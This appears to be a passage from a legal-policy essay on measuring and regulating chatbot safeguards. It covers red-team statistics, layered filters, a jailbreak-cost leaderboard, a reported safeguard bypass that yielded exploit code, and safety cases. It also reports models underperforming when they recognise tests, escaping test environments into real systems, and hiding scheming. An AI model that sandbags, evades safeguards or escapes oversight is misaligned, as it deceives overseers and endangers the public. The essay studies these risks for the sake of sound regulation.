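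The judgment does not apply fully to chatbots. A copyright filter can compare an upload with a known song, whereas a chatbot's filter has to assess new text and sometimes infer why the user wants it. The Court held that platforms cannot be required to block content if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. Applied literally to chatbots, this would rule out most useful filters. But a chatbot's provider generates the answers itself instead of carrying other people's speech, and a court would probably accept more wrongful refusals from a filter meant to save lives than from one meant to protect copyright.

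The testing rule should therefore require providers to report both how many harmful answers their safeguards stop and how many legitimate questions they block. Otherwise a chatbot that refused every medical question would get a perfect score. A right to complain would help less than it does for blocked uploads, because a nurse on a night shift cannot wait two days for a review. Giving verified professionals access to fuller answers might be a better remedy.

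### How much testing can a regulator demand?

Testing AI models is also a burden, so a regulator has to keep the tests proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) explains how to do this for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which providers must evaluate under the EU's AI Act. The article grew out of workshops organised by the Commission's AI Office, where both lead authors work, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

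In their scheme, an evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. They propose four criteria. A realistic evaluation reflects the conditions of actual use, which for cyberattacks include incomplete information and human behaviour. A sensitive evaluation can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, so a test that every model passes, or that none can pass, is of little use. A specific evaluation measures something relevant to the feared harm, such as an ability an attacker would need. A rigorous evaluation follows the science of measurement and gives valid and reliable results.

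These benefits come at a cost. Developing and running an evaluation takes computing power, time and staff, and some evaluations also intrude on the provider's business, for instance by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. Mougan and colleagues plot burden against effectiveness. If E(t) is the effectiveness of an evaluation t and B(t) its burden, their first two steps come to this:

- t is suitable if E(t) is at least E_min, the minimum level of effectiveness.
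- t is necessary if there is no other evaluation u for which E(u) ≥ E(t) and B(u) < B(t).

Among the evaluations that pass the second test, a regulator can get more information only by imposing a greater burden. Balancing means choosing one of these evaluations. The choice depends on how probable and severe the harm is, how confident the regulator is in that estimate, and how much of a burden the provider can bear. A provider also has a weaker case if it caused its own difficulties, for example by leaving too little time before a release.

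To reconcile proportionality with the precautionary principle, Mougan and colleagues suggest testing models in tiers, which avoids demanding too much too early. Evaluators begin with methods that need few resources, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so this failure may be enough to rule out an elevated risk. If the result is unclear or the model does well, evaluators move on to longer, more realistic tasks with access to tools, and continue until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

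One paper works through the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. It compares three existing evaluation methods.

| Method | What it can show | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model sees the code that contains deliberately inserted flaws. Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger. | Low, with a simple set-up |
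| BountyBench | The model works under conditions closer to those of security experts, on a wider range of tasks. Evaluators can see at which stage it fails. | Higher, because evaluators must set up and coordinate several systems |
| CyberGym | The model faces more numerous and more varied flaws in highly realistic tasks, which gives greater statistical certainty. | Apparently the highest |

None of the three methods covers every kind of cyberattack, but each can be suitable for this scenario. Each is also on the frontier, because neither of the others is as effective at a lower burden. A regulator could therefore start with HonestCyberEval and require BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk. However, Mougan and colleagues give no figures for burden or effectiveness, so a provider could dispute where each method belongs.

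Several decisions still require normative judgment. One evaluation may be more realistic and another more rigorous, and when the data are incomplete, somebody has to decide whether that difference matters for the risk in question. Somebody also has to decide when the information is worth its burden. The minimum level of effectiveness is still an open research problem. A regulator can use the frontier to identify wasteful tests, but not to determine how much certainty society should require.

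The tiers would also need to change for the chatbot rule. Mougan and colleagues mainly discuss tests of what a model can do, where failing an easy task is reassuring. For safeguards, the simplest test is an easy attack, and a filter that blocks it may still fail against a more sophisticated one. A regulator could stop early if the filter failed, because the provider would already have to fix it. If the filter held, the regulator would have to try harder attacks whenever the possible harm was serious.

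### How much risk reduction is enough?

Even a perfectly measured safeguard leaves some risk, and lawyers disagree about when a provider may stop reducing it. One standard requires providers to reduce risk as far as technically feasible, whatever the cost. Another, common in safety regulation, requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows a provider to stop once a further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. A third requires precautions that are reasonable given the probability and severity of the harm, the cost of the precautions and their effect on the system's usefulness.

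Suppose the provider of a medical chatbot can make three improvements. The first costs €1 million a year and prevents harm worth €10 million, so all three standards require it. The second costs €3 million and prevents harm worth €2 million. A strict comparison of costs and benefits would not require it, but ALARP probably would, because the cost is not grossly out of proportion. The third costs €200 million and prevents harm worth €1 million, and only the standard of technical feasibility requires it. (The figures assume that one can put a price on a patient's life, which many people would reject.)

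Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued for reasonableness while the EU was still negotiating the act. The Commission had proposed that providers of high-risk systems reduce risks "as far as possible". It took this phrase from medical device law but left out the qualification that reducing risk must not worsen the benefit-risk ratio.

In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard for medical devices that treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The European version of the standard then left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised companies to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. The companies were still weighing costs, but inspectors would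 no longer see how. This supports Fraser and Bello y Villarino's claim that the stricter wording may make risk management less trustworthy, although advice from a few consultants does not show how common the practice was.

They also warn that precautions can destroy a product's benefits. A surgical device that cuts with electricity would be safer at lower power, but with too little power it would not cut. Likewise, a medical chatbot could avoid recommending dangerous doses by never mentioning a dose. This is technically feasible and cheap, so a standard that ignored benefits might require it, even if patients then had to guess. Weighing benefits can also make the law stricter. If a system does little good and remains very dangerous after every possible improvement, a provider should not release it.

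Article 9 of the final AI Act keeps the test of technical feasibility, but covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design or by giving adequate information. The European Parliament had wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the legislators left out "reasonably". A company that wants to consider costs and a regulator that wants it to ignore them can therefore both find support in the article.

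Reasonableness is the better standard for most chatbots because it makes the trade-off visible, but it gives considerable power to whoever makes that trade-off. Engineers have no special authority to decide how much discrimination or injury the public should accept, and their employer saves money if they resolve doubts in its favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want regulators to provide guidance and the people affected to have a say. For a medical chatbot, patients and doctors could help set the acceptable rate of harmful answers before the provider sees its test results.

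## Can the effectiveness of safeguards be measured when the model is opaque?

An acceptable rate of harmful answers is only useful if someone can check whether a chatbot meets it. Testers can check this for common harms without understanding the model. Suppose they collect 1,000 harmful answers that the medical chatbot gives with its filter switched off, run them through the filter, and find that it stops 900. The filter's true success rate for such answers is probably between 88 and 92 per cent, whatever caused the chatbot to give them. Measurement becomes much harder when failures are rare, when users look for ways around the filter, or when anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

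### What testers can count

Providers use five main kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | How it works | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Harmful requests the model answers, and legitimate ones it declines |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs, often smaller AI models, check requests and answers | Harmful items the filters miss, and harmless ones they block |
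| Account and access limits | Only verified users can reach risky functions, and the provider closes suspicious accounts | The effort an unauthorised person needs to get in, and the number of legitimate users shut out |
| Human review | Staff examine conversations that a filter has flagged | Wrong decisions in either direction, and the time each decision takes |
| Incident response | The provider closes a newly discovered gap or withdraws the system | The time from the first report to a working fix, and any new errors the fix causes |

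A provider can adjust how many harmful requests its filters miss and how many harmless ones they block. In the post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude developer Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. Widening this "safety margin" catches more harmful requests but also turns away more programmers who only want to fix their own code.

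No safeguard stops everyone, so testers also estimate how much money, time or skill a person needs to get past it. A safeguard that takes an expert three weeks to bypass may deter a petty fraudster but not a foreign intelligence service. Because some people will get through, it also matters how quickly providers fix gaps. If two providers each discover one gap a month, the one that fixes it within a day exposes far fewer people than the one that takes three weeks.

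AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK's AI Security Institute on preventing misuse, recommends that developers proceed in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which kinds of attacker they must withstand, and what assumptions this involves.
2. List the safeguards that the finished system will have. Besides safeguards within the system and limits on access to it, these include measures that keep both working over time.
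3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from expert testers who try to get past them, and have outsiders gather or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since people keep finding new ways around safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together show that the system meets the requirements, and will continue to.

Setting the requirements is the first step and matters most for the law, because nobody can test a bare claim that a chatbot is safe. AISI suggests that developers derive the requirements from their own policies and commitments. A regulator could set them instead, which would stop a company from choosing an easy target. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI also gives an example of how the results can support a safety case.

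### What a clean test proves

Testers sometimes find no failures at all, and it is easy to read too much into this. Let p be the true share of harmful requests that get through. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that n of them all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that still fits the result reasonably well, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound:

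(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a safeguard passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If users then send 10 million similar requests, up to 10,000 could get through. The tests cannot show whether the real number is zero.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much existing tests can show using this method. AdvBench, a widely used public test set, contains 520 harmful prompts.

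| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts find no failure | Clean tests that bring this chance below 5% | Clean tests a cautious regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The last column is for a cautious regulator who is initially undecided about whether the system fails at the rate in the first column or at half that rate, which the regulator would accept. The regulator considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily.

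Kaur uses these figures to argue against critics who regard such tests as nearly worthless. If about one harmful request in a hundred gets through, testing 520 prompts will almost certainly reveal a failure. But whenever failures become ten times rarer, testers need ten times as many prompts, and Kaur treats 100,000 independent tests as the practical limit. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could be far too high if the failures are instructions for making a pathogen, yet even 100,000 tests have a 37 per cent chance of finding none.

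Testers can partly get around this limit by counting a more common event. They could count every answer in which the medical chatbot gets a dose wrong, rather than only fatal recommendations. Kaur points out that this stricter scoring rule raises the failure rate that testers observe, which makes a clean result more informative. However, testers must then assume that a chatbot that gives fewer wrong doses also makes fewer fatal recommendations.

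Showing that one safeguard is better than another is harder than putting an upper limit on one safeguard's failure rate. Suppose a provider says its new filter has cut the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. According to Kaur, testers need nearly 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the chance is 23 per cent. A regulator who relied on such a small test could easily reject a real improvement as unproven.

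These numbers hold only if the test prompts are independent, and they rarely are. Testers often write many variations of one request, and a filter that stops one variation will probably stop most of the others. Suppose 3,000 prompts consist of 120 requests in 25 variations each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between the results for variations of the same request. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300.

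Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts produced bad responses only about half the time. The figure that matters to users is the share of responses that are bad, which nobody can calculate from what Anthropic published.

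### Users who look for a gap

The upper bound applies only to requests like those in the test. In terms of Poscher's analysis of probability, testers estimate how often safeguards fail within one class of requests, while an attacker searches for a narrower class in which the safeguards nearly always fail. If 1 in 1,000 harmful requests gets through, someone who tries 1,000 different ones has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. That person can then repeat the successful request or share it, and the test average no longer describes how often the safeguards fail.

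Testers can imitate such attackers by letting experts adapt each attempt to the result of the previous one. But Kaur argues that a hundred attempts by one expert are a single trial, because they depend on each other. A second trial requires a different expert to start from scratch. A company that counts the hundred attempts separately will greatly overstate its evidence.

One such trial can still be worth thousands of fixed prompts if the testers are good at telling strong safeguards from weak ones. Suppose a team gets past nine in ten inadequate systems but only one in ten adequate ones. If it fails, that result is nine times as likely for an adequate system as for an inadequate one. In Kaur's calculation, a set of fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence, if an inadequate system let 1 in 1,000 requests through and an adequate one half as many. Now suppose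 the team also gets past 85 in 100 adequate systems. Its failure is then only one and a half times as likely for an adequate system, so it proves very little. (These success rates are illustrations and do not come from real teams.)

A report that "experts could not get past the safeguards" means little unless readers know how often the same experts succeed against other systems. Testers can measure this by trying their methods on a system with known weaknesses. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such systems for comparison but almost never publish the testers' success rates.

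Ordinary users can also make a test result obsolete by using the system differently. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter for AI answers and reports its F1 scores in 17 languages on the same benchmark. The F1 score has a maximum of 100 and falls when a filter misses harmful answers or blocks harmless ones. The filter scored 87.1 in English and 88.4 in Spanish, but 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. If a chatbot with this filter launched in Britain and later became popular with Hindi speakers in India, its safeguards would become less effective even though nobody had changed them.

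Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and another public test set with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. On a similarity measure, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and only about 0.06 with the real questions. The tests may still be realistic, because the real questions came mostly from ordinary users and the test prompts may resemble what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, but providers could compare the test prompts with their own records of what users ask.

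### Two layers that fail together

Most providers combine several safeguards, hoping one will catch what another misses. This helps less when the safeguards make the same mistakes.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmful requests and has two filters, each of which misses 1 in 100. The first filter misses 10,000 requests. If the filters' mistakes are independent, the second misses 100 of those, so 1 in 10,000 harmful requests gets through both.

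Suppose a tenth of each filter's misses have a shared cause, perhaps because the company trained both filters on the same examples and neither recognises a certain kind of request. Then 1,000 of the 10,000 requests each filter misses are the same, and all 1,000 get through. Among the other 999,000 requests, each filter misses 9,000 independently of the other, so about 81 more get through both (9,000 × 9,000 ÷ 999,000). The total is 1,081, or about 1 in 925, which is almost eleven times as many as if all the misses were independent. If the filters always missed the same requests, the second one would add nothing and 1 in 100 would get through.

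*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a proposed design for layered safeguards, gives the general formula. If γ is the probability of a shared failure and each layer j otherwise misses independently with probability ε_j, the probability that all layers miss is at most γ + (1 − γ) × the product of the ε_j. Adding layers shrinks the product but does not change γ. In the example, a third filter with the same weakness would reduce the total only from 1,081 to about 1,001. *SAGE* therefore recommends layers with different suppliers, training data and methods, and warns engineers not to take independence for granted.

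Testers can measure the overlap without examining the model's internals by running the same harmful requests through each filter separately and counting how many both miss. In a test with 3,000 requests, about three would get through both filters if the filters had the shared weakness, and probably none if they were independent. But the test has to include the kinds of requests that neither filter recognises. If both filters often miss harmful requests in Hindi, for example, a test in English will make them look independent.

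### What recent tests found

Independent testers have begun to measure how much effort misuse requires. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the American research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models under identical conditions. The testers sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological and computer attacks, among other dangers. They looked for a "universal" way past the safeguards, meaning one that works for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. They also estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one.

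They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would probably cost more than $14,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, finding one cost less than $300. With Grok, $58 was enough for every area they tested, and $24 was enough for computer attacks alone.

The comparison shows a large difference between products without explaining how any of the models work. It also helps answer the legal question of what a provider could reasonably have done. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found is of a type that other developers already defend against. A regulator applying a "state of the art" standard, like the one in the EU's new bans on sexual deepfakes, could use such results to show that a provider has fallen behind.

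The dollar figures are less reliable. They apply to an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools, and for some models a skilled attacker found about ten times as many ways to bypass the safeguards. Only one attacker has to pay the cost if the result then spreads online. An attacker refused by one chatbot can also try another, so even excellent safeguards on two models do limited good while two comparable models remain easy to misuse.

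Another way to measure safeguards is to compare the same model with and without them. In June 2026, Anthropic released its model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations, while Fable 5 had strict filters and went to the public. When the filters detect a request about computer attacks, they pass it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of the ability to carry out such attacks, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Because both versions use the same opaque model, the difference between their scores must come from the safeguards. Separate tests are needed to measure how well the safeguards work against someone trying to evade them.

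The same release also shows how long it took to correct a safeguard in practice. Fable 5 appeared on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify a number of software weaknesses and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington cited national security. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It trained a new filter, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day.

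The correction therefore took less than three weeks, during which nobody outside the approved organisations could use the model, legitimately or otherwise. Anthropic says the new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also wrongly blocks more routine programming requests. That figure covers one known technique and does not measure how well the filter handles others. The company also found that several weaker models could identify the same software weaknesses, so the gap in the safeguards had probably added little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but government researchers also tested the old and new safeguards and, by its account, thought them extraordinarily strong.

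A count of known gaps in a model's safeguards would treat them all alike. Anthropic has proposed rating each gap by how much it adds to what existing tools can already do, how many harmful tasks it makes possible, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A regulator would need a similar rating, or a provider with twenty trivial gaps would look worse than one with a single disastrous gap.

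Catching more harmful requests does not always mean wrongly blocking more harmless ones. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the successor model, Fable 5.1, because it was better at computer attacks, yet the company reports fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a gap of critical severity. As with the upper bound, how much that finding shows depends on how thorough the search was.

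### Anthropic's decision to hold back new models

A company can also make a model's release depend on its safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's decision to pause the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic made that decision because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause will last until the filters improve, and is separate from the company's decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

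The decision closely fits the idea of abstract danger. Anthropic judged that a certain type of system, a more capable model with the existing filters, was too dangerous for general use. It did not point to a particular imminent attack or claim to have found anything alarming inside the models.

The decision would be incomplete as law. The pause is voluntary, like the White House commitments, and outsiders can't check whether the company is right to end it unless they know the standard. A regulator would have to define the standard in numbers, such as the largest share of harmful requests the filters may miss, the largest share of legitimate requests they may block, and the number of expert teams that must have tried and failed to get past them.

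Misuse filters also deal only with harmful users. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped from internal test environments, and some broke into real computer systems while pursuing a task. No user had asked for this. Anthropic separately limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. A regulator would have to test those safeguards separately from the misuse filters.

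### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measurements assume that the provider runs the model on its own computers. If a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how a model works), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. That person can leave out the filters, and the developer has no accounts to close and no staff who see the conversations. Trained refusals come with the copy, but users can change them by training the model further. If someone discovers a gap, the developer can fix the next version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

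Testing an open-weight model with its recommended filter helps predict how it will behave for careful businesses that install the filter, but is almost no help in predicting what it will do for criminals, who can leave it out. To assess misuse, testers have to measure what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. Missing safeguards do little harm if the model can't help with a serious attack even then, but if it can, there is no reliable safeguard left to measure.

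Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. On its website, AISI reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well in computer attacks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Strong filters on a closed model may therefore keep a new ability from criminals for only about half a year. That delay can still be valuable if software companies use it to fix the weaknesses the model would find.

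### What outsiders cannot see

Someone who tests a chatbot through its public website sees only the requests and the answers. If the chatbot refuses, the tester often cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability to answer, its training led it to refuse, or a filter blocked the request. The difference matters because a missing ability still protects people after someone switches the filter off. Even a long series of refusals does not prove that the model could never produce the harmful answer, though a single reproducible example proves that it can.

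Some models can recognise a test and behave differently. Kaur warns that if a model deliberately performs worse when it recognises a test of dangerous abilities, the test will find less danger than there is. Adding more prompts does not help, since the model may underperform on all of them.

Evaluators with access to the system behind the website can answer many of these questions without understanding how the model produces its outputs. They can switch off the filters to see what the model can do, test each layer separately to find shared weaknesses, and check whether the test prompts resemble what users ask. They can also compare the version they tested with the one the company later releases.

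Anthropic has taken in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and given them what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require such embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments and tests. Evaluators with permanent access can see decisions and incidents that a company might leave out of a report. But they may become reluctant to criticise the company if they rely on its goodwill to keep their access, which is a good reason to give them a legal right to it.

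Deeper access also makes an evaluation more burdensome, and Mougan and colleagues weigh that burden against the evaluation's value. A company may reasonably fear that outsiders will leak its methods or its users' conversations, and AISI accepts that developers need not share every detail with everyone involved. Testing from outside should be enough for a film chatbot. A model that might help someone make a pathogen justifies much deeper access, particularly because outside tests are least informative about rare failures.

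The deepest form of access is to the model's internal calculations. Interpretability researchers use these calculations to try to explain why a model behaves as it does. By the end of 2026 they could link many parts of a model to recognisable concepts, so large models are not completely opaque. But knowing what a part responds to is not enough to predict how billions of parts will together handle a request that nobody has tried. Amodei treats transparency as a matter of degree when he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

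Interpretability would be most useful where testing is weakest. It might show that a model refuses only certain familiar wordings, or that it processes inputs differently when it recognises a test. A regulator would still need to know how often such findings are wrong. Kaur calculates how much weight to give clean test results but leaves the weight of interpretability findings to future work. One way to estimate it would be to give researchers models with deliberately hidden faults and count how many of the faults they find. The regulator could then treat interpretability as another test with an estimated error rate and combine its results with those of the other tests.

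### Claims that do not depend on understanding the model

A provider can support several useful claims about its safeguards by testing alone, as long as it words them narrowly. If the safeguards miss nothing in 3,000 independent tests, it can say that they probably miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests of the kind tested, in the same language and version. It can state how many legitimate requests it blocks, which is usually easier to measure because there are so many of them to sample. If expert teams that regularly defeat weak safeguards have failed against its own, it can report that and how much they spent. It can also use its records to show how quickly it closed earlier gaps.

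For common harms this is enough to judge a system, and here Poscher's claim that the law can do without full transparency holds up well. The courts that reviewed the dog ordinances wanted reliable statistics or experience, and a regulator can obtain both for a medical chatbot. But someone has to test again when there is a new model, a new group of users or a newly discovered gap, because the earlier results no longer hold.

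Testing alone cannot show that safeguards are impossible to bypass, or that they will fail less than once in a million attempts by people who keep looking for new methods. Those are the claims that matter for a model that could help start a pandemic, so its provider would need to rely on something other than filters. For instance, the provider could show in careful trials that the model gives laypeople no real help even with the filters off. If the trials show that it does help, the provider can restrict the model to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, or keep it off the market.

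## How does a test of safeguards compare with a safety case?

Safeguard test results can be part of the evidence in a safety case, which is an argument that a whole system is safe enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, under which the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

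### How a safety case is built

Suppose the provider of the medical chatbot has to make a safety case. It would need five things:

1. **A top claim.** The chatbot will cause fewer than one serious injury per million answers about medicines.
2. **A setting.** The claim covers the current version, in English, for adults in Britain, with the dose check switched on.
3. **Sub-claims.** The database contains the right doses, the check stops nearly every answer that departs from them, and staff fix new faults within a day. If all the sub-claims are true, the top claim should follow.
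4. **Evidence.** Pharmacists have reviewed the database, testers have measured the check, and the company's records show how long earlier repairs took.
5. **Doubts.** Perhaps the testers spelled every drug name correctly, which patients often don't. The provider can test misspelled names, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt as part of the residual risk.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn the argument in a safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) offer developers a checklist of common defeaters. For example, an argument may assume what it is meant to prove or use a key term in two senses. Developers should also ask whether they have looked for evidence against their claim.

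In a safety case, the provider must explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. A low score on a hacking test supports that claim only if the test resembles a real attack, so the provider must also show that it does.

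### From reactors to AI models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 and had extended them to offshore oil and gas installations by 1992. They suit regulation in which the state sets a goal and each operator explains how it will meet it. Carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings now use them too. By 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence below.

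In 2024, two influential papers recommended safety cases for the most advanced AI models, largely because other dangerous industries already relied on them. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a machine and keep it up to date until they scrap the machine, while most AI safety cases deal with the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made over years, and a test flight without a crash is only one late piece of evidence. If AI developers leave out the earlier stages, the record of safety cases in aviation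 is little reason to trust theirs.

The criticism is fair, but AI developers cannot simply copy engine designers, who can calculate what a thicker blade will do. Nobody can calculate how a change in training will affect every answer of an opaque model, so developers have to rely more on testing the finished product. They can still record the choices that matter, such as whether they removed texts about pathogens from the training data.

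### Three ways to argue that a model is safe enough

The simplest argument is that the model cannot cause the harm. Evaluators give it tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and if it does badly even with expert help, it probably can't help a criminal either. A provider who can show this may not need safeguards against that harm. The argument no longer holds once somebody gives the model better tools or trains it further, and it also fails if the evaluators didn't draw out the model's full abilities.

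If the model is capable of the harm, the provider can argue that safeguards prevent it. A test of safeguards supplies most of the evidence for that argument.

A provider can also argue that the model would not cause the harm even if it could. This argument matters most for a model that acts on its own, which may secretly pursue a goal its developers never intended. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, suggest testing whether developers could detect such a model. The developers would receive perhaps a hundred models that behave identically, some of which follow instructions only while someone is watching, and would have to identify those from their internal workings alone. Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding about a model's internals that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Behavioural evidence has improved since then. Feakins and colleagues cite work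 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. But a model that had learned to hide its scheming would produce the same result.

Even an argument about safeguards depends a little on this trust, because the test results are useless if the model behaves differently afterward.

### One pathogen risk, two methods

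Suppose careful trials have shown that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The provider can no longer argue that the model lacks this ability, and wants to release it with filters, identity checks and account bans.

A regulator who tests the safeguards sets requirements in advance. For example, the filters may miss at most 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and block at most 1 in 100 legitimate questions about biology. Three expert teams that regularly defeat weaker systems must also each spend a month looking for a general way past the safeguards and fail to find one. Safeguards that meet these requirements pass, and the regulator does not have to estimate how many people want to make a pathogen.

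A safety case does need that estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through one for misuse by an amateur acting alone with less than $30,000. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase expected harm by more than a limit T. To support this, the developer argues that the model could add that much harm only by helping amateurs in this one way, that the added harm stays below T while the safeguards work, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

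The developer pays testers well for getting harmful requests answered and records how long they take. It does not ban their accounts, which would interrupt the search. Instead it adds the time a ban would have cost them, which a separate team measures by trying to get new accounts. The result is an estimate of how much the safeguards slow a user down. Suppose someone makes Q useful requests a week, so that r requests take r/Q weeks without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards takes E(r) weeks more. If p(t) is the chance of success after t weeks, then

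p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q).

The person reaches the same chance of success, only later, and many will have given up by then. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the average harm from a success, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. The harm that the assistant adds is R with the assistant minus R without it.

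In an example with invented figures, 20 people try each year. Eighteen give up after 10 weeks, and two continue for 40 weeks. The safeguards make everything take four times as long.

| Situation | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 40 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 4% | 0.26 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0 | 1% | 0.02 |

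If a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average, the assistant adds 258 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 18 with them. If the limit T is 25, the provider may release the assistant with safeguards. But if four of the 20 people continue for 40 weeks instead of two, the figure with safeguards rises to 36 and release is not allowed. Nobody can measure how persistent such people are, so the decision depends on an expert's guess. The regulator's test doesn't need that guess, but it cannot show whether making an attacker four times slower is enough.

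The safety case also covers what happens after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden discovery that makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to do the work. A developer who corrects the problem within one month is therefore quick enough. Anthropic took less than three weeks to correct Fable 5. Clymer and colleagues concede that this reasoning is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests or happen within days. For those, a provider would need safeguards that hardly ever fail, which is the hardest thing for tests to show.

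### The two methods point by point

| | Test of safeguards | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | How well the safeguards work | Whether the system keeps harm below a limit in its setting |
| Burden of proof | On the regulator or the provider, depending on the statute | On the provider |
| Capability of the model | Matters only if the rule exempts harmless models | Comes first and may settle the matter |
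| Unknown failures | Count only if testers stumble on them | The provider must look for them and allow for those it may have missed |
| Threshold | Failure rates, cost of evasion, repair time | Expected harm or a level of risk |
| What a court can review | Whether the measurements were sound and met the limits | Whether the reasons and evidence support the conclusion |

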